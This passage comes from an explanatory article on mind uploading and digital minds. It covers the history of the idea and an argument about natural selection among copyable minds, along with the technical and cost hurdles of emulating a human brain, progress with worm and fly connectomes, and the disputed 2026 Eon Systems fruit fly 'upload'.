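# Uploading and Digital Descendants: Copying Human Minds into Software, and Natural Selection among Digital Minds

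## What are uploads and digital descendants?

Uploading is the proposed copying of a human mind into software. Technicians would scan a brain in fine detail, build a computer model from the scan, and run the model. The running copy is called an upload. If it were faithful enough, it would remember what the person remembered and behave as the person would have behaved. Nobody has made an upload, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) found that work on the human brain had not gone beyond proofs of concept. Some people are making plans anyway. In 2018 Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, paid a $10,000 deposit to Nectome, a start-up that hoped to preserve customers' brains for later digitisation. "I assume my brain will be uploaded to the cloud," he told a reporter. Nectome still does not offer the service, according to *Afterlife* (Costandi, 2026).

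Survival after death is only one reason for the interest in uploading. A mind that runs as software could be copied like other software, so uploads might one day outnumber or replace biological people. Artificial minds that come only from human culture and design, rather than from brain scans, might do the same. Digital descendants are digital minds of either kind, regarded as humanity's successors.

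### The basic terms

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of an entire brain that reproduces its internal causal workings, as well as its outputs, at a chosen level of detail. "Whole" has no standard definition, so Zanichelli and colleagues set their own threshold of at least 90% of the neurons in the original brain.

An upload is an emulation that resembles a particular person's brain more than it resembles anyone else's. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, distinguish this from an emulation that only shows the full range of human behaviour and learning, which could wake, sleep and learn without matching any particular person. They also list two further achievements, that the emulation is conscious and that it is a continuation of the original person, but leave both aside as philosophical questions.

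An AI system, here, is an artificial mind that engineers build or train rather than copy from a brain. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compares uploading to "porting" software, which means moving a program to a new kind of machine. Programmers can port a program without knowing how it works if they understand the language it is written in. In uploading, the "language" is the behaviour of small brain units such as synapses and cells. Someone who had modelled those units and recorded how they connect could run the whole model without knowing how it produces thought. Building an AI system is closer to writing a program from scratch. Sandberg and Bostrom mostly agree, but add that researchers would need some understanding of how brains function, if only to know which data to collect.

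The term "digital mind" covers both kinds. Here, as in Sotala (2012), *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, it means any mind that runs on a computer, whether or not it is conscious. Some writers use the term more narrowly. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, reserve it for computer systems capable of subjective experience, which excludes a highly intelligent machine that feels nothing.

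### Simulation and emulation

Researchers in this field distinguish simulation from emulation, though the two words mean much the same in ordinary speech. A simulation matches what a system does, while an emulation does so by going through the same internal steps.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible, whereas a true emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. More training on the same diary would not help, because many different brains could have produced those pages and the text doesn't contain enough information to identify which one did.

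Sandberg and Bostrom give a formal version. Let a system have an internal state x(t), which changes according to a rule f that takes in the current state and any inputs I, and let a function g turn the state into outputs O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t)).

A model has its own state X, rule F and output function G. It simulates the system if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from a matching state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the system if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The extra condition rules out a model whose inner workings are wrong but whose output function G still produces matching outputs.

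Taken strictly, this definition is too demanding for a brain model. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so two runs that start almost identically can end up very different. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own random noise. An upload that met this standard would say something the original person might well have said, though not necessarily what that person was about to say next.

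### What a software mind could do

A digital mind consists of a file and a machine that runs it. Whoever controls both could do several things that nobody can do with a living brain.

- Copy it exactly. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, puts the time needed at perhaps minutes or hours, and the copy would have all the original's skills from its first moment. For comparison, Sotala cites nine months of gestation, two to three decades before a person can do productive work, and a cost of $216,000 to $252,000 to raise an American child to 18.
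- Back it up. If an accident destroyed the machine, a stored copy could start again on another one, having lost only the experiences since the last backup.
- Pause it, or return it to an earlier state. Sotala describes an upload that someone saves while it is rested and keen to work. When it tires, they delete it and start the saved version again.
- Speed it up or slow it down. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, think it likely that digital minds with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than people, given enough hardware.
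- Send it over a network. The mind could travel as data and wake up in a machine or robot body at the other end.
- Edit it. An upload running a thousand times faster than before would find the world unbearably slow, and Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, supposes that one of its first changes to its own program would be to delay the onset of boredom.

Speed and editing need more caution than the rest. The usual argument for speed compares components: AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* sets a neuron's peak rate of about 200 Hz against roughly 2 GHz for a microprocessor, a ratio of ten million. But a computer needs many cycles to work out what one neuron does, so the ratio is no guide to how fast a whole emulated brain would run. Nor does extra hardware always buy extra speed. Sotala cites Amdahl's law: if a fraction f of a program can run in parallel,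 n processors make it 1/((1−f) + f/n) times faster. A program that is 95% parallel can therefore never run more than 20 times faster, however many processors its owner adds. (The brain does a great deal in parallel, so the limit may be a loose one for uploads.)

Engineers can design an AI system so that its parts are easy to understand and edit, but perhaps nobody would understand the code of an upload. Sotala suggests editing uploads by trial and error, which would mean making thousands or even millions of copies, altering each one differently, testing them for a long time and deleting the failures. This raises an ethical question, because the copies might be conscious.

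These abilities belong to whoever holds the file, who may not be the upload. Hanson worried that an upload who lost a single copy to pirates might end up with millions of copies tortured into slave labour. People can already copy and reset AI systems, and Belrose (2026), a former AI researcher, argues in *AIs are not people* that this is a reason they can never be conscious, because living things change irreversibly and have no backup. Most of the writers below assume that a copyable mind could still be a mind in the full sense.

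### A short history

The idea of mechanical successors is much older than the computer. In June 1863, four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the English writer Samuel Butler sent a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Butler asked what sort of creature would succeed humanity as ruler of the earth, and answered that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He suggested that usefulness to people shapes machines as natural selection shapes animals. He expected the machines to be free of jealousy and avarice and to keep humans much as humans keep horses and dogs, though they still depended on people to reproduce them. The satirical letter ends by calling for the destruction of every machine.

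The successors Butler imagined were purely mechanical. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, added a way for people to join them. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, from which he adapted *After Life*, a robot surgeon transfers a conscious patient's mind to a computer one layer of brain at a time. Moravec welcomed a future in which machine minds matched human ones. He thought culture would then "break free of its limiting Darwinian roots", because our descendants would design their own offspring with foresight instead of leaving them to blind chance.

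Hanson, then an AI researcher and later an economist, came to nearly the opposite conclusion in 1994, arguing that copying would bring Darwinian evolution back. Human values hardly evolve on the timescale of modern history, because a few centuries span only a dozen or so generations and the world changes faster than that. Uploads could reproduce as fast as factories could build hardware for them, and a copy would inherit its original's values far more reliably than a child does. He expected wages to fall as a result, although total wealth would rise. He assumed uploads would arrive before human-level AI, but his point about copying also holds if AI comes first, since an AI system is just as easy to copy.

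Hanson thought almost everyone could gain from the change if institutions handled it well. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, asks in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) whether competition among freely copying minds might instead remove consciousness, or leave conscious minds with nothing but work. He argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, the belief that evolution will go on improving things because it has so far led to richer and more intelligent life.

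All this assumed that uploading was possible. In 2007, specialists in brain scanning, neuroscience and computing met at a workshop in Oxford to discuss what it would require. The resulting roadmap, by Sandberg and Bostrom, set out the technologies that uploading would need and the assumptions that might turn out to be false. It deliberately left out the social consequences. More recent work on selection has shifted towards AI systems. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models a population of AI systems that design their own successors while humans decide which systems receive computing power, an arrangement similar to the one Butler described.

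### The central argument

Put together, these writings contain an argument that runs roughly as follows.

1. Minds become copyable. Either brain emulation succeeds, or AI systems, which are copyable from the start, come to count as minds.
2. Copying becomes fast and cheap, so that the number of minds can grow about as quickly as anyone can supply hardware for them.
3. Selection acts on whatever copies itself most. If some kinds of mind leave more copies than others, and the copies keep the traits responsible, those kinds make up a growing share of the population.
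4. What spreads need not be what we value. Fitness, in this setting, is the number of copies a type can be expected to leave in a given environment compared with its rivals. It is not a measure of merit.

Each step can be disputed separately. A critic can object to the first by arguing that brains are too sensitive to fine detail to be emulated. Emulation needs some scale below which the details stop mattering, and Sandberg and Bostrom concede that it would be infeasible if no such scale existed. This objection applies to uploads but not to AI systems, for which the doubt is whether they are minds at all.

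The second step depends on money and law as much as on technology. Even if a copy takes only minutes to make, it needs a computer to run on and someone to pay for it. Governments might also restrict copying, though Hanson doubted that bans would work without strong international agreement and expected some secret copying even then.

The third is less automatic than it sounds. Selection requires differences, and exact copies of one mind have none. Differences must come from different originals, experience after copying, or deliberate editing. People may also keep control over what gets copied, as they do in Harris's model. Harris shows that even then, without further assumptions, fitness need not rise over time.

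The fourth step is hard to reject outright because it claims only that things could go badly. Bostrom argues that we can't dismiss it by pointing to evolution's good record of producing minds, language and love, because we would see a good record whatever the odds had been. If life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, anyone able to ask about the odds would still be living on one of the others. And even if progress up to now was close to inevitable, the conditions that favoured it could change once minds can copy themselves. Bostrom does not predict that they will, and he thinks the evidence supports agnosticism.

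## What would it take to run a human brain as software?

The method researchers have in mind for uploading a human brain would destroy the original. Technicians would preserve the brain, slice or swell it, image every piece under a microscope, and use software to trace each neuron through the images and correct the tracing errors. They would use the traced structure to infer how each cell behaves, then run all the cells together as one model connected to a real or simulated body. Apart from preservation, nobody has done any of this for a whole human brain at the resolution an upload would need.

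### Preserving the brain

Brain tissue deteriorates once blood stops flowing, so the first step is to stop the decay. Technicians can fill the brain with chemicals that limit ice crystals and then cool it, or they can pump in aldehydes, which link proteins together and hold them in place. Aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation combines the two. According to *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025), it preserves the connectome (the complete map of which neurons connect to which) and probably keeps most molecules where they were. But it stops all activity, and the brain's electrical and chemical gradients run down.

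Losing the brain's electrical activity may matter less than it sounds. Surgeons sometimes cool patients so deeply that this activity stops, yet their long-term memories and personality survive with little harm. The review *Structural brain preservation* (2024) cites this as evidence that long-term memories depend on the brain's structure and can survive a pause in activity. Short-term memories probably need continuous activity, so an upload might wake without remembering the person's last moments.

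Good preservation is harder in a hospital than in a laboratory. In animal studies, researchers can begin under deep anaesthesia while the heart is still beating. With people, they must wait until the heart has stopped and a doctor has declared death, by which time clots may block the vessels that should carry the preservative. The same three researchers surveyed 334 American physicians for *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (2026). Of these, 44.3% thought it should be legal to start before the heart stops in an unconscious patient who had chosen both assisted dying and preservation, and 28.8% disagreed.

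### Slicing, swelling and imaging

The thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, are about 50 nanometres wide, and the gap between two neurons at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres. An ordinary light microscope blurs together details less than about 250 nanometres apart. Electron microscopes avoid this limit by using a beam of electrons instead of light. In one common version, technicians stain the tissue with heavy metals, cut it into sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick and image each section. Software then aligns the images into a block of voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels.

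Electron microscopy shows shape in great detail but very little chemistry. The images don't reveal which neurotransmitter a cell releases, which receptors sit at a synapse, or how many ion channels of each kind a membrane contains. Gap junctions, the tiny pores that let current pass directly between some neurons, are also hard to find.

Scanning is also slow. The fastest microscopes split their beam into 91 and average 100 to 200 million voxels a second, including downtime. A brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres contains about 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels at 10 nanometres a side, so one microscope would need at least 190,000 years. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that roughly 30,000 microscopes could finish in a decade, which is consistent with that rate. They price an advanced instrument at $0.5 million to $10 million, so 30,000 would cost $15 billion to $300 billion before maintenance and staffing.

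Expansion microscopy reveals finer detail by enlarging the tissue. Technicians embed a slice of fixed tissue in a gel that swells in water and pulls the tissue's contents apart evenly. After sixteen-fold expansion, two points that were 20 nanometres apart are 320 nanometres apart, and a light microscope can distinguish them. A whole brain expanded this much would fill about five cubic metres. The technique also recovers some of the missing chemistry, because fluorescent antibodies attach to chosen proteins and let researchers tell excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones and see gap junctions.

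So far, though, researchers have labelled only about 20 kinds of protein in a single sample. The gel can distort the tissue, and nobody has tried the method on anything close to the size of a human brain. In the best demonstration of dense tracing, a standard microscope imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. At that speed, one microscope would take about 900,000 years to image a human brain. Other expansion systems image voxels more than 50 times faster, but at a resolution too coarse for tracing. If someone combined that speed with the resolution needed for tracing, expansion would probably be the cheaper route, because the microscopes cost far less.

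### Tracing the neurons and paying for it

When images are 20 nanometres apart, one millimetre of axon passes through 50,000 of them, and a single tracing mistake can cut off everything beyond it. Tracing software makes split errors, which break one neuron into pieces, and merge errors, which fuse two neurons into one. People have to find and fix both. In the largest human sample so far, about one cubic millimetre of cortex, expert reviewers needed more than 3.5 hours per neuron, and the first release included 104 corrected cells out of roughly 16,000.

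Proofreading a human brain's 86 billion neurons at 3.5 hours each would take 300 billion hours, or a year of full-time work for about 150 million people. PATHFINDER, an AI tool from Google Research, has made proofreading 84 times faster on high-quality images. The same speedup on a whole human brain would still leave almost two million person-years of work, so proofreading would have to become almost completely automatic.

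Another approach is to make neurons easier to tell apart. The research organisation E11 Bio uses viruses to give neurons random combinations of 18 marker proteins, which act as a barcode. If software loses track of an axon at a damaged slice, it can look for the same barcode on the other side. Using 25 markers would give 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possible codes. A human brain has far more neurons than that, but sharing a code causes confusion mainly when the two neurons are connected. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this would affect only about 10 million cells. Delivering the markers is harder, because neurons must make the proteins themselves, so the viruses would have to reach them while the person was alive. The intravenous virus that Zanichelli and colleagues describe reaches only 5–20% of brain cells.

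The cost of mapping a connectome has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron in today's money for the first worm connectome, published in 1986, to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the same project, extends the trend to about $1 by 2030. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Schons calculates that mapping a human connectome for a billion dollars would require a cost of about one cent per neuron. Multiplying each price by the human brain's 86 billion neurons gives the following totals.

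| Cost per neuron | Where the figure comes from | Cost for a human brain |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Rodent neurons today, proofreading alone | $86 trillion |
| $100 | Larval zebrafish today, all steps | $8.6 trillion |
| $1 | Projection for about 2030 | $86 billion |
| $0.01 | Target for a billion-dollar project | $860 million |

The $100 figure understates the cost for people, because mammalian neurons are larger and branch more than those of a baby fish. The projection to $1 also assumes a hundredfold fall in a few years, when the previous fall of about that size took almost four decades. It could still happen, because proofreading accounts for most of the cost and AI is improving that step fastest. Schons, who led the 2025 project, expects proofreading to become basically automatic. If it does, he estimates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion and later ones tens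 of billions, since the microscopes would already exist.

Storing images of a whole human brain at 10-nanometre resolution, with two bytes per voxel, would take 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, between an eighth and a sixth of the world's estimated storage capacity in 2025. The web edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 to 1.4 zettabytes, which matches one byte per voxel. Compression can already shrink such images 128-fold without spoiling the tracing of neurons, which would reduce the two-byte total to roughly 20 exabytes. Storing that much would be expensive but possible.

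### From a wiring diagram to working cells

A connectome alone is not enough to run a brain as software, because it leaves out how readily each neuron fires and how strongly each synapse acts. In a small animal, researchers can measure these properties by stimulating one neuron and recording from others. In people, surgeons have inserted probes that record about 100 neurons at once for 10 to 20 minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues think single-neuron recordings of a whole human brain will never be feasible.

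The alternative is to infer behaviour from structure. Some evidence suggests this can work. In one region of mouse cortex, the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength. The plan is to learn many such relationships in animals small enough to record and scan completely, then apply them to larger brains. But very different settings can produce the same overall activity, so a model may match every available recording and still have the wrong settings. There would be few recordings to check a model of a human brain against.

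The first human emulations may be generic human brains rather than uploads of particular people. Schons expects researchers to pool data from many brains to fill the gaps, so the resulting emulation would not have any one person's memories.

### Computing power and a body

The simplest common model of a spiking neuron, called leaky integrate-and-fire, has one equation:

τ du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R·I(t)

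Here u is the voltage across the cell's membrane, I is the incoming current, R is the membrane's resistance, and τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks back to its resting level, u_rest. When u reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and u resets. A computer needs 4 to 40 arithmetic operations to simulate a millisecond of this model. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the opening and closing of ion channels, needs from a few hundred to more than a thousand operations. But synapses outnumber neurons by more than a thousand to one, so they usually account for most of the computation.

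Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a whole human brain would take about 10 exaFLOP/s (10¹⁹ arithmetic operations a second) and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. The memory alone would require 12,500 to 37,500 chips with 80 gigabytes each, or about 3,500 to 10,400 newer chips with 288 gigabytes each. Schons gives the same figures for a simulation that uses the simplest kind of model neuron, so a more detailed one would need more.

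AI companies already own clusters with more raw speed than this. The bottleneck is moving data, because a conventional simulation updates every neuron and synapse about 10,000 times a second and the chips must keep exchanging signals. When researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simple neurons on about 14,000 chips, the model ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, even though it had far fewer synapses per neuron than a real brain. Programs that update a synapse only when a signal arrives could cut the arithmetic by a few orders of magnitude, but they would still have to keep the state of every synapse in memory. Copying the file might take minutes, but every running copy would need its own cluster, which would add to the cost of each copy.

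The model would also need a body, because a brain without input or output soon stops working normally. Researchers disagree about how closely this body must resemble the original. A generic one might change the person, because motor skills fit the length and weight of a person's own limbs, and hormones from the rest of the body affect mood and drives. But people lose limbs and receive cochlear implants without becoming someone else. Zanichelli and colleagues report the view that the body would not have to match the original exactly if the emulated brain could adapt to it, which would require the ability to learn.

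### A brain that cannot learn

Learning is the biggest gap in the plan. Synapses change with use, which neuroscientists call plasticity. Some changes fade within seconds, others last for days or longer, and over days or weeks neurons also grow new branches and lose old ones. A scan records the brain at a single instant, so the size of a synapse may show how strong it is at that moment, but not what would make it stronger.

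Neuroscientists do have candidate rules. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity, the change in a synapse's strength, Δw, depends on the time Δt from a spike in the sending neuron to a spike in the receiving one. A standard form is:

Δw = A₊·exp(−Δt/τ₊) if Δt > 0
Δw = −A₋·exp(Δt/τ₋) if Δt < 0

The synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires first and weakens if it fires second. A₊ and A₋ set the size of these changes, and τ₊ and τ₋ set how quickly they shrink as the gap between the spikes grows, typically over tens of milliseconds. The rule is too simple, because the effect of a pair of spikes also depends on how fast the neurons are firing and whether the spikes come in bursts. More detailed versions count groups of spikes or track calcium flowing into the cell.

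Choosing between these rules, and finding their constants for every type of synapse, would require watching synapses change for hours or days while measuring the molecules responsible. Current methods can't do that at scale. The microscopes that show synapses most clearly need dead tissue, so they can't be used to track a synapse over time.

Both scenarios that Zanichelli and colleagues use to estimate computing needs therefore leave out long-term plasticity, and they acknowledge that such emulations could not form new memories. An upload like this might remember its childhood but have no lasting memory of anything since the scan. It could perhaps use its existing skills to do short jobs, like the worker in Sotala's example whose owners keep restoring a rested copy, but it could not learn a new job or get used to a new body.

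Adding a rough learning rule might make things worse. An error in the rule alters synapses all over the brain, and these changes accumulate from day to day, whereas an error in one fixed connection affects only that connection. The upload could start out faithful and gradually become a different person, or stop functioning.

Researchers disagree somewhat about whether the definition of a brain emulation should include learning. In the web edition, Zanichelli and colleagues describe a minimal brain emulation that needs nearly all the neurons, an accurate connectome, a variety of cell types and realistic timing, but they do not list plasticity. Schons includes plasticity among the requirements for any viable emulation. A model that cannot learn could still be very useful to neuroscientists, but Schons's standard seems right for uploads.

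The problem may be easier than it looks if synapses of the same type follow the same rules in everyone, because researchers could then work out the rules once and reuse them for each new brain. They can already keep human brain tissue removed during neurosurgery alive for a while and stimulate its cells one at a time, although a slice in a dish may not behave as it would in a living person.

### How much detail is enough?

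All these estimates depend on which details a model can safely leave out. In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating a human brain would take 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second, depending on the level of detail. The top of that range is a hundred billion times the current 10-exaFLOP/s estimate.

On the most optimistic view, an emulation could model each neuron as a single point, provided the wiring is right. But a real neuron's branches can process signals locally before they reach the cell body, which a single point can't reproduce. Some researchers think two to five connected compartments per neuron would capture this in many situations, while others expect to need hundreds. If the motion of individual molecules mattered, emulation would be infeasible for now, because simulations at that level cover a few microseconds at most and seem unrealistic even for one whole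 neuron.

A brain model may also need to include more than neurons and ordinary synapses. Glia, the brain's other main family of cells, influence how neurons fire. So do hormones and hundreds of neuropeptides, signalling molecules that linger and spread in ways a wiring diagram doesn't show. These molecules clearly affect behaviour. Worms that lack particular neuropeptides behave abnormally, and oxytocin influences how human mothers bond with newborns. Nobody knows whether a model could represent these influences with a few average levels or would have to track them cell by cell. Zanichelli and colleagues argue that the only way to find out is to build detailed models of small animals and test which details improve the match with the real animals.

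Experts are divided too. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists in 2024, and 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of patterns of connection and synaptic strengths rather than molecular or subcellular details. But a majority also said that reading a memory from a brain would require measuring the types and locations of individual biomolecules in at least some cases. The two answers are compatible, because a synapse's strength depends partly on its receptor molecules, but the second suggests that grey images alone would not always be enough.

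The survey also asked whether an ideally preserved brain would retain enough information for someone to decode at least some long-term memories. The median answer was a 41% probability, but the field is divided, with answers clustered around 10% and 75%. The median was almost the same, at 40%, for an emulation that reproduced the original's long-term memory behaviour, which needs far more information. Perhaps many respondents think that if one memory is readable then nearly all of them are, or perhaps their answers only roughly reflect how optimistic they are.

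I would not rely heavily on any of these figures. Of those the researchers reached, only 7.3% of the computational neuroscientists and 12.1% of the memory specialists took part, and one of the three authors works for a foundation devoted to preservation. The memory specialists were less optimistic about decoding memories (a median of 30%, against 50% for the others), though the difference could be due to chance. The American physicians gave a median of 25.5% on a similar question about revival, but few of them study how memories are stored.

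When the question allowed for detailed recordings of the same animal's brain cells before death, the median probability respondents gave for a successful emulation rose from 40% to 62%. Nobody knows how to make such recordings in a human.

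## How far has brain emulation got, and will other digital minds come first?

Nobody has faithfully emulated any animal's nervous system, even that of a worm with only 300 neurons. Researchers have got furthest with small animals, because they can map the whole brain and observe much of its activity in the living animal. Most of the figures below come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Species | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once |
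|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Whole nervous system, in several individuals | About half |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing not fully checked | 70–80% |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Brain and nerve cord, in both sexes | Part of the brain |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 0.2% of the brain | About 1% |
| Human | 86 billion | 0.00007% of the brain | About 100 cells |

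Mapping a brain is easier to scale up than recording its activity. A chemically fixed brain can be stored for years before it is imaged under a microscope, but recording requires a living animal and reaches only as deep as light or electrodes can.

### Forty years with the worm's wiring

Biologists published the first wiring diagram of the nervous system of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, in 1986. They spent 15 years tracing neurons by hand on printed microscope images, and combined parts of five different worms. Other teams have since mapped about ten individuals. The worm has only about 300 neurons, and an ordinary computer can run a model of that size, so if a wiring diagram were enough for an emulation, someone would probably have emulated the worm by now.

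Many of the worm's signals do not follow its wiring, which makes emulation harder. Researchers used light to activate its neurons one at a time and watched how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The responses often differed from predictions based on anatomy, because neurons also release chemicals that act beyond the synapse. The worm has genes for more than 300 neuropeptides, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation that accounted for them. Up to 40–50% of the synaptic connections can also differ between two worms of the same age and sex, and nobody knows how much this matters for an emulation.

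Existing models reproduce a few behaviours. OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, has a simulated worm that can crawl, but signals pass only from its nervous system to its body, so it can't react to its surroundings. BAAIWorm, from 2024, sends signals both ways. It models 136 neurons in fine detail, connects them to a body with 96 muscles, and zigzags towards attractive chemicals as a real worm does. But its makers checked only five of the model neurons against electrical recordings from real ones. They adjusted the synapses until the network's overall activity looked right, and many other settings might have worked just as well.

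Simeon and colleagues (also 2024) ignored the wiring and trained artificial neural networks to predict a worm's brain activity from its earlier activity. With recordings from 284 worms, the networks could predict up to about 20 seconds ahead. For the type of network that improved fastest, each doubling of the data divided the error by about 1.57. At that rate, predicting 180 time steps ahead (about two minutes) instead of 20 would take some 8,400 worms, and the result would still be a simulation rather than an emulation.

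### Fish and flies

A zebrafish larva is transparent, so researchers can film nearly all of its brain. In one two-hour recording, they followed more than 70,000 neurons while the fish watched moving patterns. They took about one image a second, which is roughly a hundred times too slow to follow its fastest neurons. Voltage imaging, which tracks electrical changes directly, has captured more than 200 images a second across a quarter to a third of the brain, but so far in only one fish.

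*A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes a preliminary dataset that combines activity and wiring from the same larva. Researchers need data like this to learn how a neuron's structure determines its behaviour. In an encouraging early test, Vishwanathan and colleagues built a simple model from about 3,000 mapped neurons in one fish, and it correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position in recordings from 20 fish. Another team combined the wiring of part of an elephantnose fish's hindbrain with other data to produce what Januszewski and Jain call the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain so far.

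The largest finished connectomes are of fruit flies. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of a female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. It didn't include the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. A later map of a female, published in *Nature* in June 2026, includes both. Rachel Wilson, a neurobiologist at Harvard, describes maps of the brain alone as "kind of a brain in a vat" in The Transmitter's article on the later map, *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new embodied connectome reveals*.

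The male map is bigger still, with 166,691 neurons across the brain and nerve cord, so researchers can follow a signal from the eyes to the legs. Its primary paper, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), was a preprint before it appeared in *Cell* in September 2026. The reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about half an hour per neuron, compared with more than 3.5 hours for each human neuron that experts have corrected.

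Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the female map into a working model in 2024. They represented every neuron with the simple leaky integrate-and-fire equation, set each connection's strength by counting synapses, and used predicted neurotransmitters to decide whether the connection excites or inhibits. The model predicted which neurons respond to particular sensations and identified pathways that real flies use for feeding and grooming. This is probably the best evidence so far that wiring alone carries a lot of information about function.

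### Mice and humans

For mammals, researchers have mapped only samples of brain tissue. The largest from a mouse is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Researchers now aim to map ten cubic millimetres, or 2–3% of a mouse's brain. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre.

Researchers have simulated much larger networks of neurons than they have mapped. In November 2025 the Allen Institute in Seattle and Japan's University of Electro-Communications presented a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, with about nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Nobody has a connectome of a whole mouse cortex, so the team generated the wiring from data about cell types and the connections between regions, rather than copying a particular mouse. The simulation is good evidence that a computer can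 run a model of that size, but much weaker evidence that the model works like a mouse's cortex.

### The fruit fly "upload" of March 2026

In early March 2026 Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of the San Francisco start-up Eon Systems, posted a video of a virtual fly. The fly walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean dust from its antennae, walks on and eats. Beside the fly, dots in the shape of a fly's brain flicker above the caption "simultaneous brain emulation".

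On 8 March the company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026) that this was "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". Millions of people saw the claim. He said the brain model needed only the graph of connections, their strengths, a map of which neurons excite and which inhibit, and a simple equation for each cell. He also acknowledged that the fly could not form long-term memories, and that nobody had scanned the body the brain came from.

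Two days later the company published a more cautious technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The team had joined Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing virtual fly body with 87 joints. The two exchange information every 15 milliseconds, in a loop:

1. An event in the virtual world activates sensory neurons. Sugar on a leg activates taste neurons, for example, and dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
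2. The brain model works out how activity spreads through its roughly 140,000 neurons.
3. Software reads a few output neurons, mostly descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. Two of them steer, another sets forward speed, and others trigger grooming or feeding.
4. Separate control programs turn these commands into movements of the joints. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again.

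The brain model therefore only sets the speed and direction of walking. The walking itself comes from a program that engineers had already trained to imitate real flies. The Eon team used a handful of descending neurons, while a real fly has more than a thousand, and chose by hand how strongly each one should affect the body. The visual system came from a separate model, and the team called its activity "somewhat decorative" because it hardly affected what the fly did.

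Critics argued that almost any brain model could have produced the same video. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* argues that a simple script would do, one that makes the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* similarly argues that the body's control programs could smooth random signals into convincing steps. Researchers had already made a realistic virtual fly without a connectome. That fly, described in Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life*, walks and flies under the control of an artificial neural network that learned from recordings of real flies. A reporter for The Verge who had studied animal behaviour could not work out what the 91% figure measured.

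The critics also objected to the word "upload", because an upload is supposed to copy a particular individual. Eon's model used one fly's wiring, but nobody knows what that fly had learned, and nobody tested whether the model behaved like it. The visual model's makers built it from a repeating template rather than from a single fly's circuit.

Andregg replied that uploading comes in different levels. Preserving Hope answers that on this view Shiu's model was already a partial upload in 2024, as was any other brain model that used real anatomy. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, conceded that the virtual fly was not a full copy. "Maybe we ought to call this a digital twin or an embodied model," he said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*.

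The critics seem right about the word. Connecting a brain model to a body is useful engineering. The model probably did pass signals from taste and touch along roughly the right pathways, but Shiu's earlier work had already shown that, and the video adds little evidence about how faithful the model is. The field is so small that few of its experts are fully independent of the company. Shiu co-wrote *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* with four others, and Andregg lists Hanson and Sandberg among Eon's advisers.

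### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton and her colleagues at the University of Washington posted a preprint called *The digital sphinx*. They had connected a virtual fly's body to a model of the worm's nervous system, even though the worm has no legs. They left the worm's neural connections fixed and put an artificial network between its motor neurons and the fly's muscles. They then trained the artificial network with deep reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, until the fly walked realistically.

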